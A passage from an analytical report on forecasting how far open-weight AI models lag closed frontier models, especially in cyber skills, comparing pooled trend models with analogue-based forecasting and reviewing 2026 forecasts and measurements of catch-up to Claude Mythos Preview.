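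The analysis excludes some clocks. If the same two models start and stop several clocks on one benchmark, it keeps only one. Many benchmarks also lack results for important models, so the first model on record to cross a threshold may not be the first that could have done so. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, to judge whether a missing model would probably have changed the lag much, and they dropped the datapoint if so. They sometimes overruled Claude, but only to keep datapoints it had rejected.

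About 110 datapoints remained, from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose tasks are not openly available. The researchers drew a smoothed curve through each group. The curve's height at any date is a weighted average of the lags, with the most weight on clocks that stopped near that date. The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate a 90% band around each curve, resampling the datapoints and redrawing the curve many times.

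The lags in the previous section come from these curves. After a low point around January 2025, the lags are 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The public and private curves have nearly the same shape although they share no benchmarks, which is decent evidence that the fall and rise are real. The difference in level is harder to interpret. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, in which case the private figure is more accurate. But private benchmarks are often run on open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. A few closed developers may also have had some access to tasks in the private benchmarks, which would make their lead look longer than it is.

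CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports the first explanation. CAISI ran the model on its own rented chips and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. The model still did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that were not public, so a hosting fault is unlikely to be the cause in this case. But the test covers only one model, and it doesn't show how much of the difference across all 17 benchmarks comes from tuning.

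### A regression with a term for each benchmark

The smoothed curves describe the past and stop at the last datapoint. A forecast needs an equation that continues beyond it. The simplest one for lags from several benchmarks is

ln L<sub>i</sub> = μ + βt<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>b</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>.

Each observation *i* is one stopped clock on some benchmark *b*, and the symbols mean the following:

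- L<sub>i</sub> is the lag in months.
- t<sub>i</sub> is the release date of the open-weight model, in years after a chosen starting date.
- μ is the logarithm of the typical lag on a reference benchmark at the starting date.
- β is the trend. The lag is multiplied by exp(β) each year, so a β of −0.69 halves it and a β of 0.2 lengthens it by 22%.
- γ<sub>b</sub> is the difference between benchmark *b* and the reference benchmark. The lag on *b* is exp(γ<sub>b</sub>) times as long, and γ is zero for the reference.
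- ε<sub>i</sub> is everything the other terms leave out, from errors in the scores to a developer's decision to hold a model back.

For example, if the reference is a public benchmark with a typical lag of 5 months, and the lag on a private benchmark is 9 months, then γ for the private benchmark is ln(9/5), or 0.59. If β is 0.2, the forecast lag on the private benchmark one year later is 5 × 1.8 × 1.22, or 11 months.

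The range around that forecast depends on the scatter of the ε terms. If their standard deviation is 0.6 (an invented figure) and there are about 110 observations, the 80% prediction interval runs from roughly 5 to 24 months, which is the central estimate divided and multiplied by 2.2. That is still a wide range, but it is narrower than the one calculated from three analogues in the previous section, where the factor was 6.8.

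The benchmark terms keep a change in which benchmarks are used from looking like a change in the lag. Suppose researchers mostly used public benchmarks in 2024 and mostly private ones, where lags are longer, in 2026. A regression without γ would show the lag growing even if it had stayed the same on every benchmark. With γ, the trend comes only from changes within each benchmark. This works only if the benchmarks overlap in time and have clocks that stopped at different dates. If one benchmark covers only 2023 and another only 2026, the regression can't separate a change over time from a difference between the two tests.

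Using the logarithm of the lag keeps forecasts above zero, but it excludes lags of exactly zero. Epoch AI's matching rule does produce such lags, as when Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models. To include them, the forecaster has to add a small constant to every lag or model the lag in months instead.

Extrapolating from the regression is valid only under several conditions:

- **The trend continues.** β has to stay the same after the last observation. That means the things that set the lag, such as the cost of imitation and developers' willingness to publish weights, have to keep changing as they did before.
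- **The new capability resembles the old ones.** A new benchmark has no γ of its own, so the forecaster must borrow one from the existing benchmarks and accept a wider range.
- **The observations carry separate information.** Several clocks that stop with one release are not several independent tests of the trend.
- **The dates fit the question.** With t set to the open-weight model's release, the equation predicts how old a gap will be when it closes. Predicting how long today's gap will last requires dating each lag from the closed model's release, and then the gaps that are still open have to enter the calculation too.

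The first condition has failed once for the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line to the best models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. Progress was somewhat faster than this projection, probably because the first reasoning models came out that month and other developers quickly adopted the approach. Epoch AI later estimated the rise at 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for those with it.

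A change in the trend is also hard to detect soon after it happens. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* typically detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also gave a false positive in 38% of the simulated histories with no acceleration.

### The case for pooling

The best argument for a pooled model is that individual lags are noisy. In April 2026, a forecaster who took DeepSeek V4 Pro as the precedent would have started from a lag of eight and a half months, and one who took Kimi K2.6 would have started from five. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and much of the difference comes from where each score fell relative to a flat stretch of the closed frontier. Averaging over many releases cancels much of this error. With the invented standard deviation of 0.6, estimating the typical lag from three independent lags would give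 a standard error of about 40%, and using 110 would reduce it to about 6%. The real improvement is smaller because many of the 110 lags end with the same releases, so they are not independent.

A pooled model also provides an estimate of its own error. Epoch AI's first average had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so readers had little reason to make much of a later change from three months to four. A forecaster who uses analogues can also give a range, but it comes mostly from judgement, and nobody can recompute it from the data.

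Finally, pooling makes it harder to choose a convenient precedent. Someone could cite R1 and o1-preview to argue that open-weight models are close behind, or GPT-3 to argue the opposite. A rule such as "every threshold at five-point intervals" includes both kinds of case.

The forecaster still makes choices, including which benchmarks to use, which datapoints to reject and what counts as a match. But Epoch AI reported its average lag under both matching rules, and the threshold analysis came with published data, code and reasons for rejecting datapoints. A critic can therefore change one choice, rerun the calculation and see how much the result changes, which is much harder when a forecast relies on someone's sense that two releases are alike.

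## What do forecasting tests outside AI show?

Researchers have tested forecasts based on comparable cases against other methods in labour disputes, takeovers, investments, films and consumer electronics. These fields have many finished cases, so researchers can hide the outcomes, collect forecasts and count the errors.

### Structured analogies in conflicts

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people who forecast from analogues usually stop looking once they find one that supports the answer they already have in mind. To counter this, they proposed a fixed procedure called structured analogies. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many analogues as possible, notes how each one resembles and differs from the target, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome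 to one of the target's possible outcomes. The administrator then follows a set rule and forecasts the outcome of the highest-rated analogue.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Averaged over the eight conflicts, guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, on a one-tailed test. The published version of the study (2007) gives the same accuracy figures.

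Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, but the margin ranged from 42 percentage points in the dam dispute (92% against 50%) to 2 points for a manufacturer's decision about new plants (38% against 36%). In the takeover, structured analogies scored 8% and unaided experts 0%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Unaided experts did better in the nurses' dispute.

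Accuracy also rose with the number of analogues an expert could think of, from 38% for one to 56% for two or more. It reached 60% among experts who had at least two analogues and direct experience of the closest one, though that figure comes from 23 forecasts. General experience did not help. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports a companion study in which undergraduates scored 29%, almost as much as the unaided experts.

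Errors cancelling out across analogues can't explain why several were better than one, because the rule used only the highest-rated analogue. When Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that combined all the analogues, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Experts who can recall several cases may have a better closest match, or they may know more about the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the experts decided how many analogues to list. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random.

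The value of the fixed rule is clearer. In 22 cases, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the expert's own analogues. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while applying the rule to the same analogues would have been right 45% of the time.

All of these forecasts were choices from a list, but forecasting a lag means estimating a length of time. The closest evidence on that is an older experiment, described by Green and Armstrong, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people to predict how long a computer assignment would take them. Most predictions were too optimistic, but people who had first recalled similar tasks were less so, and they were twice as likely as the others to finish within their own estimate.

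### Reference classes, investments and films

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, blamed such optimism on what they called the inside view, in which people treat a problem as unique and forecast from their plans for it, neglecting the statistics of past cases. In the outside view, or reference-class forecasting, a forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases, looks at how their outcomes were distributed, and decides where in that distribution the new case belongs.

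The best-known example comes from Daniel Kahneman's work on a school curriculum in Israel. Members of his team predicted that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew of other curriculum teams how long those had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. In Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, the estimate was seven to ten years. The project took eight years. The colleague included the teams that had failed, which a list of finished projects would have left out.

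Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, applied the same approach to construction and information technology. The online chapter *The outside view* cites his 2008 catalogue of planning mistakes in such projects and recommends checking planners' figures against an estimate from a reference class.

A reference class is a set of analogues that includes every case fitting a description, not only the two or three that come to mind. In this respect it resembles a pooled average. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports a study of private-equity investments in which a reference class gave better results than a few analogues familiar to the decision maker.

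McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment of this kind. A private-equity group first used its own plan for a current investment to forecast the return, and the median forecast was about 50% a year. The group then filled in a table of comparable investments and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. This shows how far the forecast departed from precedent, but testing its accuracy would require the investment's eventual return.

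The other study by Lovallo and colleagues concerned film revenues. They compared regression models with similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with the idea that closer cases should count for more. In the simplest version of such weighting, the forecast is

Σ s<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> / Σ s<sub>i</sub>,

where y<sub>i</sub> is the revenue of past film *i* and s<sub>i</sub> is its similarity to the new one. Suppose three films earned $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, and their similarity ratings are 8, 6 and 2. The weighted forecast is $67.5 million, compared with a plain average of $100 million. The similarity-based method forecast better than the regressions. Film executives seem to use much less information than this. When McKinsey Quarterly asked the head of a major studio how many analogues he typically used, he said one, and the most he had ever used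 was two.

Accountants have found a similar advantage in forecasting company earnings, with a computer choosing the analogues. *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbor Matching* (2021) tested the approach on annual data from 1978 to 2018. For each company, the method finds earlier cases of companies with similar earnings histories. The forecast is the median of what those companies earned next, according to *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors*, another version of the study. In forecasts one year ahead, the method's average error was about 27% smaller than that of a popular regression model. Here the researchers could tune the definition of similarity, including how many years of history to match, on thousands of past cases before testing it on later ones.

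Without such data, people can argue indefinitely about which cases belong in the class. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls this "reference class tennis". It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different class and get a different answer. The economist Robin Hanson replied that forecasters should prefer categories that a substantial intellectual community has already found useful. That advice works for films, which have established genres, but AI capabilities have no comparable categories with a forecasting record.

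### The Bass model and its two parameters

Marketing researchers have the longest record of using numbers from old cases to forecast new ones. They forecast how quickly people will buy a new kind of product, not how quickly rival developers will match an AI capability. But they face the same difficulty before launch, because the product has no history of its own.

Their standard tool is a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Let *m* be the number of people who will eventually buy the product and *Y* the number who have bought it so far. The rate of new purchases is

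dY/dt = (p + qY/m)(m − Y).

The last factor is the number of people who haven't bought yet. The first is the rate at which they buy, and it has two parameters:

- *p*, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people buy regardless of what others have done.
- *q*, the coefficient of imitation, sets how much that rate rises as more people own the product.

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 sets of estimates from 15 articles. Their averages, as Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, reports them, were 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. In a market of a million households, these values imply 30,000 purchases in the first year, about 40,000 in the second and 53,000 in the third, if one calculates year by year. Sales peak after

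ln(q/p) / (p + q)

years, or about 6.2 years with these averages.

The 213 estimates contain less information than 213 independent estimates would, because several researchers used the same data. Sultan and colleagues examined the effect of this overlap and how the estimates varied with the kind of product, the country and the estimation method. They also proposed combining the general average with a new product's early sales, a form of partial pooling.

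How well the parameters transfer depends on what differs between the old case and the new one. Farley and Lehmann reviewed 18 international studies of buying behaviour, including the meta-analysis, in *Cross-national "Laws" and Differences in Market Response*. Differences between countries tended to be smaller than differences between products or between the models' technical details. In one study, a model of spending on new durable goods based on American data fitted European countries fairly well, but one based on pooled European data fitted better.

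The parameters are also hard to estimate from a short history. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) tracked how the estimates for twelve innovations changed as later sales figures were added. According to Albers's summary, when the last observed number of buyers was 10% higher, the estimate of *m* rose by 5% and that of *p* by 15%, while that of *q* fell by 10%. Estimates from an analogue that is still spreading will therefore differ from those made once its history is complete.

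It is uncertain whether *q* even measures imitation. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004), in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, note that the same S-shaped sales curve can arise when people differ in how ready they are to buy. They found that *q* was larger relative to *p* in countries with more unequal incomes. One explanation is that poorer households buy later because they have to wait for the price to fall, not because they copy richer ones. A good fit doesn't establish why a product spread as fast as it did, and the reason matters when forecasting whether the next product will spread the same way.

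### Forecasting new electronics from old ones

In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran the most direct test of how many analogues to use and how to choose them. They fitted a Bass curve to the American sales records of each of 23 products launched before 1995, such as colour televisions, fax machines and camcorders. They then used the resulting values of *p* and *q* to forecast 210 annual sales figures for 21 later products, such as digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. The error in the table is the average yearly miss as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

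| Source of *p* and *q* | Error | Error without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| The product's own sales (hindsight) | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| The best single analogue (hindsight) | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 23 analogues | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Five most similar analogues | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on product features | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Three most similar analogues | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Most similar analogue | 64.9% | 60.5% |
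| One analogue chosen at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Published averages, two sources | 69.0% and 103.1% | 70.2% and 89.7% |

A good analogue usually existed, but the forecasters couldn't identify it in advance. If they had known which of the 23 products to use each time, the error would have been 30%. Goodwin and colleagues scored similarity on 13 features, including portability, launch date and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy the product. Forecasts based on the most similar product by this measure were not significantly better than forecasts based on one drawn at random.

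Using several analogues helped more than choosing them carefully. When the researchers averaged randomly chosen analogues, the error fell as they added more, but most of the gain came from the first five or six. The products' *p* and *q* were noisy numbers, and averaging reduces noise. In the conflict study, combining all the analogues made forecasts worse because weak analogues could outweigh the one an expert thought closest. Lags are also numbers measured with error, so the electronics result is the better guide for them.

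The regression shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Its equations explained 63% of the variation in *p* and 84% in *q* among the old products (both on a logarithmic scale), yet its forecasts were no better than the plain average of all 23. Albers reports a similar result for a model of 20 consumer products. It explained 85% of the variance in the data used to fit it, but its predictions were unsatisfactory in cross-validation, which tests a model on cases left out of the fit.

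Averaging also can't remove an error that all the analogues share. The newer products had higher values of *q* than the older ones, and the regression forecasts of *q* were too low by 0.26 on average. With *p* at 0.03, raising *q* from 0.38 to 0.64 moves the sales peak from 6.2 years after launch to 4.6. Every analogue came from before 1995, so no weighting of them could have revealed the change. Goodwin and colleagues recommend using recent analogues, even though their records are shorter, or adjusting old ones for the change.

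Their errors are probably lower than a company would achieve in practice. They set *m*, the eventual size of the market, from the new products' actual sales. They also dropped products with fewer than five years of data, which tends to exclude failures. Even with these advantages, the typical error was about half of a product's average annual sales.

### One model for many different series

The electronics test pooled products of one broad type. A pooled model can also do well when the cases have little in common, which is harder to explain. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) compared two ways to forecast a large set of series, such as the sales of every item in a shop: a local approach, which fits a separate model to each series, and a global approach, which fits one model to all of them.

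A global model can give different series different forecasts, because its input is each series' own history. If one item's sales rebound after every fall and another's keep falling, the same function can predict a rebound for the first and a further fall for the second. Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that for any set of local forecasts, some global function produces the same ones. That function may need a longer history as input than the local models do, since two series with identical recent values would otherwise get identical forecasts. It may also need to be more complex than any of the local models.

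The advantage comes from overfitting, which happens when a model learns the accidents of its data along with the pattern. Suppose there are *K* independent series with *N* effective observations each, and errors lie on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − δ, the average error on new data is less than the average error on past data plus a penalty:

√[(ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK)].

*C* is the number of possible models the method chooses from. If a local approach picks one of 1,000 functions for each of *K* series, it chooses from 1,000<sup>K</sup> combinations, so ln *C* grows with *K*. If a global approach picks one of 1,000 functions for the whole set, ln *C* is the same however many series there are.

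With 100 series, 20 observations each and δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.42 for the local approach and 0.05 for the global one. The global model could fit the past worse by up to 0.37 and still have the better guarantee. It could also be far more complex than any single local model. These are worst-case bounds, so they suggest which approach is likely to do better but don't prove it for a given dataset.

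The experimental results are mostly consistent with the theory. On 617 monthly series from an old forecasting competition, one linear model with 25 parameters beat standard local methods, one of which needed about 1,600 parameters for the whole set. Similarity between the series does not explain such results. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly divided another monthly dataset into ten groups and fitted one model to each group, accuracy improved, although the series within a group were no more alike than before.

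A simple pooled model can be clearly worse than separate models when the series are very different. On the full set of 100,000 series from a later competition, ranging from hourly to yearly data, the three local methods had errors of 0.76 to 0.77, on a scale where a simple seasonal forecast scores about 1. A global linear model scored 0.93 and a global neural network 0.81. The network did slightly better than the best local method, 0.7596 against 0.7618, only after the researchers gave it extra information about each series, such as whether it was hourly or yearly.

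The theoretical argument also holds only if the series are independent of one another and the aim is a low average error over the whole group. For a single series, the local model has the better worst-case guarantee if both models are chosen from the same set of functions. The global model is fitted to all the series together, so it may fit the series of interest poorly.

### What carries over to AI releases

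The AI data meet the independence condition poorly, because many of the roughly 110 lags in the threshold analysis end with the same few releases. Epoch AI's data include eleven open-weight models that each beat every earlier open-weight model, but even these are not fully independent, because some come from the same developers.

The penalty formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the analysis's 17 benchmarks carry only as much information as two independent series, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the penalty is 0.47 for separate models and 0.36 for a pooled one. The pooled model's advantage shrinks from 0.37 to 0.10, and treating unlike capabilities as one could easily cancel what remains. A low average error across all capabilities is also of limited use to a defender who wants to know when a particular hacking skill will become downloadable.

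The advice to average five or six analogues is hard to follow for a similar reason. The six cases covered so far are GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, DALL-E 2, o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. But the lags for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both end with Llama 3.1 405B, so a delay at Meta would have lengthened both. DALL-E 2 generates images, and GPT-3 dates from a time when few companies were trying to build such models. The six together are still a better starting point than any one of them, because the electronics test gives little reason to trust anyone's choice of the closest case.

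The drift in *q* means that products launched before 1995 were a poor guide to how fast later ones would spread, because they spread more slowly. Similarly, the long lags for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from conditions that had changed by the time of o1-preview. In both fields, forecasts based on old cases can all be wrong in the same direction, and a forecaster has to correct for this with evidence from outside the set.

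The conflict study applies most directly to predicting whether a developer will publish a model's weights, which sales data can't address. An open-weight model appears only if a developer that has matched the capability decides to release one. A few people with competing interests make that decision, as in Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts. An expert who knows how several companies made this choice before could rate those cases, and a fixed rule could turn the ratings into a forecast. Judging by the conflict study, such a forecast would beat unaided judgement but still often be wrong.

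## How did forecasts of open-weight catch-up turn out?

In November 2024, an Epoch AI study covered by Time put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI thought the lag might shrink if Meta released the weights of its next model, Llama 4. The lag did shrink, but because of models from other developers.

Epoch AI used a different calculation for its later averages of three and four months, so sources that used one method throughout are better evidence that the lag fell. On the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag fell by more than half between December 2024 and June 2026. In cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in mid-2026.

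Meta published the first Llama 4 weights in April 2025, more than two months after DeepSeek released R1. The lag was shortest around R1's release, according to the analysis of 17 benchmarks. The timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, lists four Llama models up to July 2024 and none after that. The later entries are nearly all from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), with one from OpenAI.

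A forecast that gets the number right for the wrong reason can fail the next time. Suppose, to take invented figures, that Meta has a 50% chance of releasing a model good enough to shorten the lag. If nobody else can do it, the lag has a 50% chance of shrinking. If five other developers each have an independent 25% chance, the probability that at least one of the six succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 88%, and Meta's decision matters much less. Real developers learn from one another, so their chances are not independent. But a forecaster who still believed in 2025 that the lag depended on Meta would have missed the other developers who mattered more by then.

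A pooled trend avoids this mistake because it doesn't require forecasters to predict which developer will set the next record. But forecasters who rely on it get no warning if the developers that have been setting the records stop publishing weights.

### Four forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because several forecasters predicted when others would match it and several groups later measured the result. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its cyber skills. Epoch AI estimated it was about seven months ahead of the trend in those skills.

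Anthropic expected others to catch up in 6 to 12 months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company thought AI was improving so rapidly that the ability would eventually spread to many other models. That is a judgement about the general pace of progress, with no named precedent or fitted trend line.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published that same week in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that somebody usually reproduces a capability in the open 6 to 18 months after it exists inside a closed laboratory. This is an informal pooled range, and it measures from an earlier point than the other forecasts do, since a laboratory has a model before it announces it.

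Lambert doubted that the usual delay would apply to cyber skills, though he saw reasons on both sides. He thought open-weight developers could stay fairly close in programming, because they can learn a lot from public code. But he didn't know how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos Preview. He also guessed that it was about twice the size of other leading closed models, which he put at 3 to 5 trillion parameters, while the largest open-weight models had about 1 trillion. He asked whether open models were following closed ones by six to nine months in cyber skills too, or only in other kinds of programming.

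*How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* on the website Citizen Hacker gave the only one of the four forecasts with a probability. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on Chinese AI, gave the narrowest window. The dates in the table are calculated from 7 April.

| Forecaster | Method | Time of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Judgement from the pace of AI progress | 6 to 12 months (October 2026 to April 2027) |
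| Lambert, in Interconnects | Usual delay, with doubts about cyber | 6 to 18 months (October 2026 to October 2027) |
| Citizen Hacker | Curves fitted to the leading models | 85% chance by the end of 2026 |
| Teortaxes | Judgement | November to December 2026 |

None of the four forecasts relies purely on comparable cases, the method described for o1-preview. Lambert cited two precedents, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights in 2019 and its release of GPT-4 in 2023, but he used them to argue that earlier alarms about open models had passed, not to estimate how long catch-up would take.

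### How Citizen Hacker reached 85%

Citizen Hacker required a match on three benchmarks at once. The table shows how far the best models outside Anthropic's restricted programme were from that match in April 2026.

| Benchmark | Subject | Mythos Preview | Best other model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | 94.5% | 94.3% | 88.4% |
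| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 77.8% | 59.1% | At most 59.1% |
| CyberGym | 1,507 real software vulnerabilities | 83.1% | 68.7% | 68.7% |

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each benchmark, list the models that set a new record, leaving out restricted ones. This leaves five or six models.
2. Fit an S-shaped growth curve to their scores, or a straight line if the curve doesn't work.
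3. Find the date when the fitted line reaches Mythos Preview's score.
4. Resample the data 1,000 times and refit the line each time. The share of refits that reach the score by 31 December 2026 is the probability for that benchmark.
5. Multiply the three probabilities.

If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 95% to give a product of 85%. Multiplying them makes the forecast more cautious because it assumes that the benchmarks are independent. A model that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so the true joint probability is probably higher than the product.

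The resampling has the opposite effect. Each refit leaves out about a third of the models, so it uses only three or four different ones. The spread of the refits shows how much the line depends on particular models. But every refit assumes that scores will keep growing along the same kind of curve, so none of the 1,000 allows for the next record coming a year late.

In its notes on method, Citizen Hacker justifies using record-setting models partly by saying that the curve fits them more closely. This is weak support because records can only go up, so a rising curve will fit almost any list of them well. The site also runs a regression on all unrestricted models as a cross-check. The regression uses more data, but it describes a typical model instead of the best one, so it will usually give a later date.

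A more serious problem is that the curves don't match the forecast's target. Citizen Hacker's *When does the capability Anthropic refused to release become available to everyone?* defines the target as an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on all three benchmarks, but the curves include closed models that anyone can pay to use, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They therefore predict when any generally available model will match Mythos Preview, which is an easier target to meet.

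The difference is clearest on GPQA Diamond. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.2 points short of the threshold. The best open-weight model was 6.1 points short and, by Citizen Hacker's own estimate, gaining about 2 points a quarter. At that pace, it would reach the threshold in about nine months, in January 2027, just after the deadline. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an 85% chance that an open-weight model would pass all three tests by December.

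Citizen Hacker also reports that the forward-looking lag on SWE-bench Verified, an older software benchmark, had fallen from 440 days to 106. Adding 106 days to 7 April gives 22 July 2026. But the site keeps that benchmark only for historical context, because test material had leaked into training data.

### July to December 2026

In July, AISI published its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag. The lower figure comes from 70 short cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing longer operations. GLM-5.2 got as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its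 release but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

Adding 4 to 7 months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement would have put open-weight catch-up between August and November 2026. AISI did not make that forecast because of its warning about the April jumps, which came from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading closed models. It scored 32.2% on the 41-task ExploitBench benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

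The tests were preliminary, and one benchmark gives only a rough estimate of overall cyber ability, but a difference of 44 percentage points is too large for these limitations to explain. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general capability at release. A forecaster who used this lag to predict cyber skills would have expected an open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level around mid-July, and Kimi K3's results showed that this was too early.

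The next contender, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was released only weeks later, in August. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Citizen Hacker's mark of 83.1%, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, where the top American models had averaged 76.2% in July. These are launch figures from enthusiastic coverage, so they deserve less weight than the institutes' tests. Even taken at face value, they put GLM-5.3 ahead of Mythos Preview on CyberGym but well behind the closed leaders on ExploitBench.

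In April, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 had already scored 68.7% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.6%. On AISI's tests, the newer GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but did worse on the cyber ranges. Open-weight models may therefore match closed ones on CyberGym months before they match them in longer operations.

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless wrote that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. Anthropic knows Mythos Preview better than any outsider does, but it also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival with weak safeguards. Saying that both models have strong abilities also requires less evidence than showing that they score the same.

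Epoch AI's cyber index gives a less favourable result for GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list these scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

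No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on this index by mid-October. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests, and a five-point difference may not be reliable.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry derives the lag from the same index. Barry's estimate is longer than AISI's, but much of the difference arises because Barry measured the lag in October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. Closed models first passed 160 in April, so GLM-5.3 was about four months behind when it came out in August.

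Two more assessments appeared at the end of October. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 test scenarios at least once, the firm's best result from an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) stood by his earlier statement that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". That claim was too strong, because GLM-5.3 had scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index two weeks earlier.

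On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had reached the closed frontier of June 2026 on three new cyber ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
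| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

There were too few attempts to show that the models are equal. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. Average progress on Doing Life was also close, at step 20 of 23 for Kimi and step 19 for Mythos 5, which makes a very large difference less likely. The third range is little help in judging which model is better, since neither completed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed it in every finished run, so the best closed models were by then well ahead of both.

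Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch as a service on 24 October. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, on 4 November. By either date, the lag was within the range of 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured in July, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

### Scoring the forecasts

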